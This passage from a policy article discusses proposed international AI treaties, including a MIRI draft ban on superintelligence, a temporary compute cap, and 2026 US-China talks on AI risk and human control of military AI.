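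### Is a temporary treaty abandonment?

Finke's design would be a pause rather than abandonment, because it has an end date and members keep their chips, staff and data centres. It may not even be a full pause, since Finke says better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap on computing.

The MIRI agreement is much closer to abandonment, since it has no end date and might last for decades. But its last stage is the safe creation of superintelligence, so its members would also intend to resume development, and they would keep most of the means to do so. The drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing models.

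A treaty can be more than a pause even if its members may leave. Sweden has been free to leave the NPT on three months' notice since it joined, but its weapons program still counts as abandoned because the country no longer wanted a bomb. AI developers under a treaty, however, would still want to build better models, and a government might decide at any review that conditions were good enough to resume.

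Opinions can change during a long halt, though. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, engineers find other work, and people might get used to AI that stays roughly as it is. A temporary AI treaty could therefore lead to abandonment, as Sweden's postponement of the bomb did. Negotiators could not promise that outcome at the start, and trying to might drive away governments that wanted the benefits of AI later.

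### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have not reached any of these questions. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the talks do not concern a ban on superintelligence in the MIRI sense. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

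Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The same meetings did produce a written text on nuclear weapons, in which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must ever fight one, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans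 must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

China's account of the meeting was more general. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, says the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no limits on military systems. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would extend that idea to other operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. For example, it is unclear whether an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds would count as a human taking part.

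Bessent said the understanding would not affect competition over AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but in a speech in Shenzhen the same week he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The speech is probably the better guide to his policy, since it fits his earlier refusal to slow down.

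Beijing has been less direct. The sharpest rejection of a slowdown came from the Global Times, which attacked Amodei's proposal. This was not a government position, but it was consistent with the government's drive for its own chips. According to news reports, the Chinese texts on the September and November meetings mention managing risks but not limiting training.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to go straight to a full treaty. Their plan starts with declarations and research into verification, then adds secure channels between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China have announced such a channel, but none of the reports or notices. A channel can be useful without leading to further steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but their combined nuclear arsenals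 kept growing for more than twenty years.

### The campaign for a ban

Pressure for a treaty comes mostly from outside government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. The MIRI draft tries to show what that prohibition could look like. It concedes that the political will for a prohibition does not exist, and that one would end the United States' lead in AI, expose some secrets and hurt financial markets.

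The draft treaty's proponents acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. They reply that a race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence, which would be a far greater danger to freedom. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is a long way off, the treaty would impose surveillance now to guard against a remote risk.

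Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but says there is little data from most other countries. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace and doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Politicians have begun to take up the idea of limits. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned in an essay that people might lose control of much smarter machines. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not "wait until 2027", VOA reports.

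The Trump administration has kept to voluntary measures. In early December its new AI task force met the heads of leading companies to discuss the accord they had signed in September. The companies are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The article adds that Trump does not share the fear that AI could escape human control.

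Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and that the two would meet there, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). An agreement between the two governments to notify each other before very large training runs would be a modest next step, and would give each its first practice in checking what the other was building.
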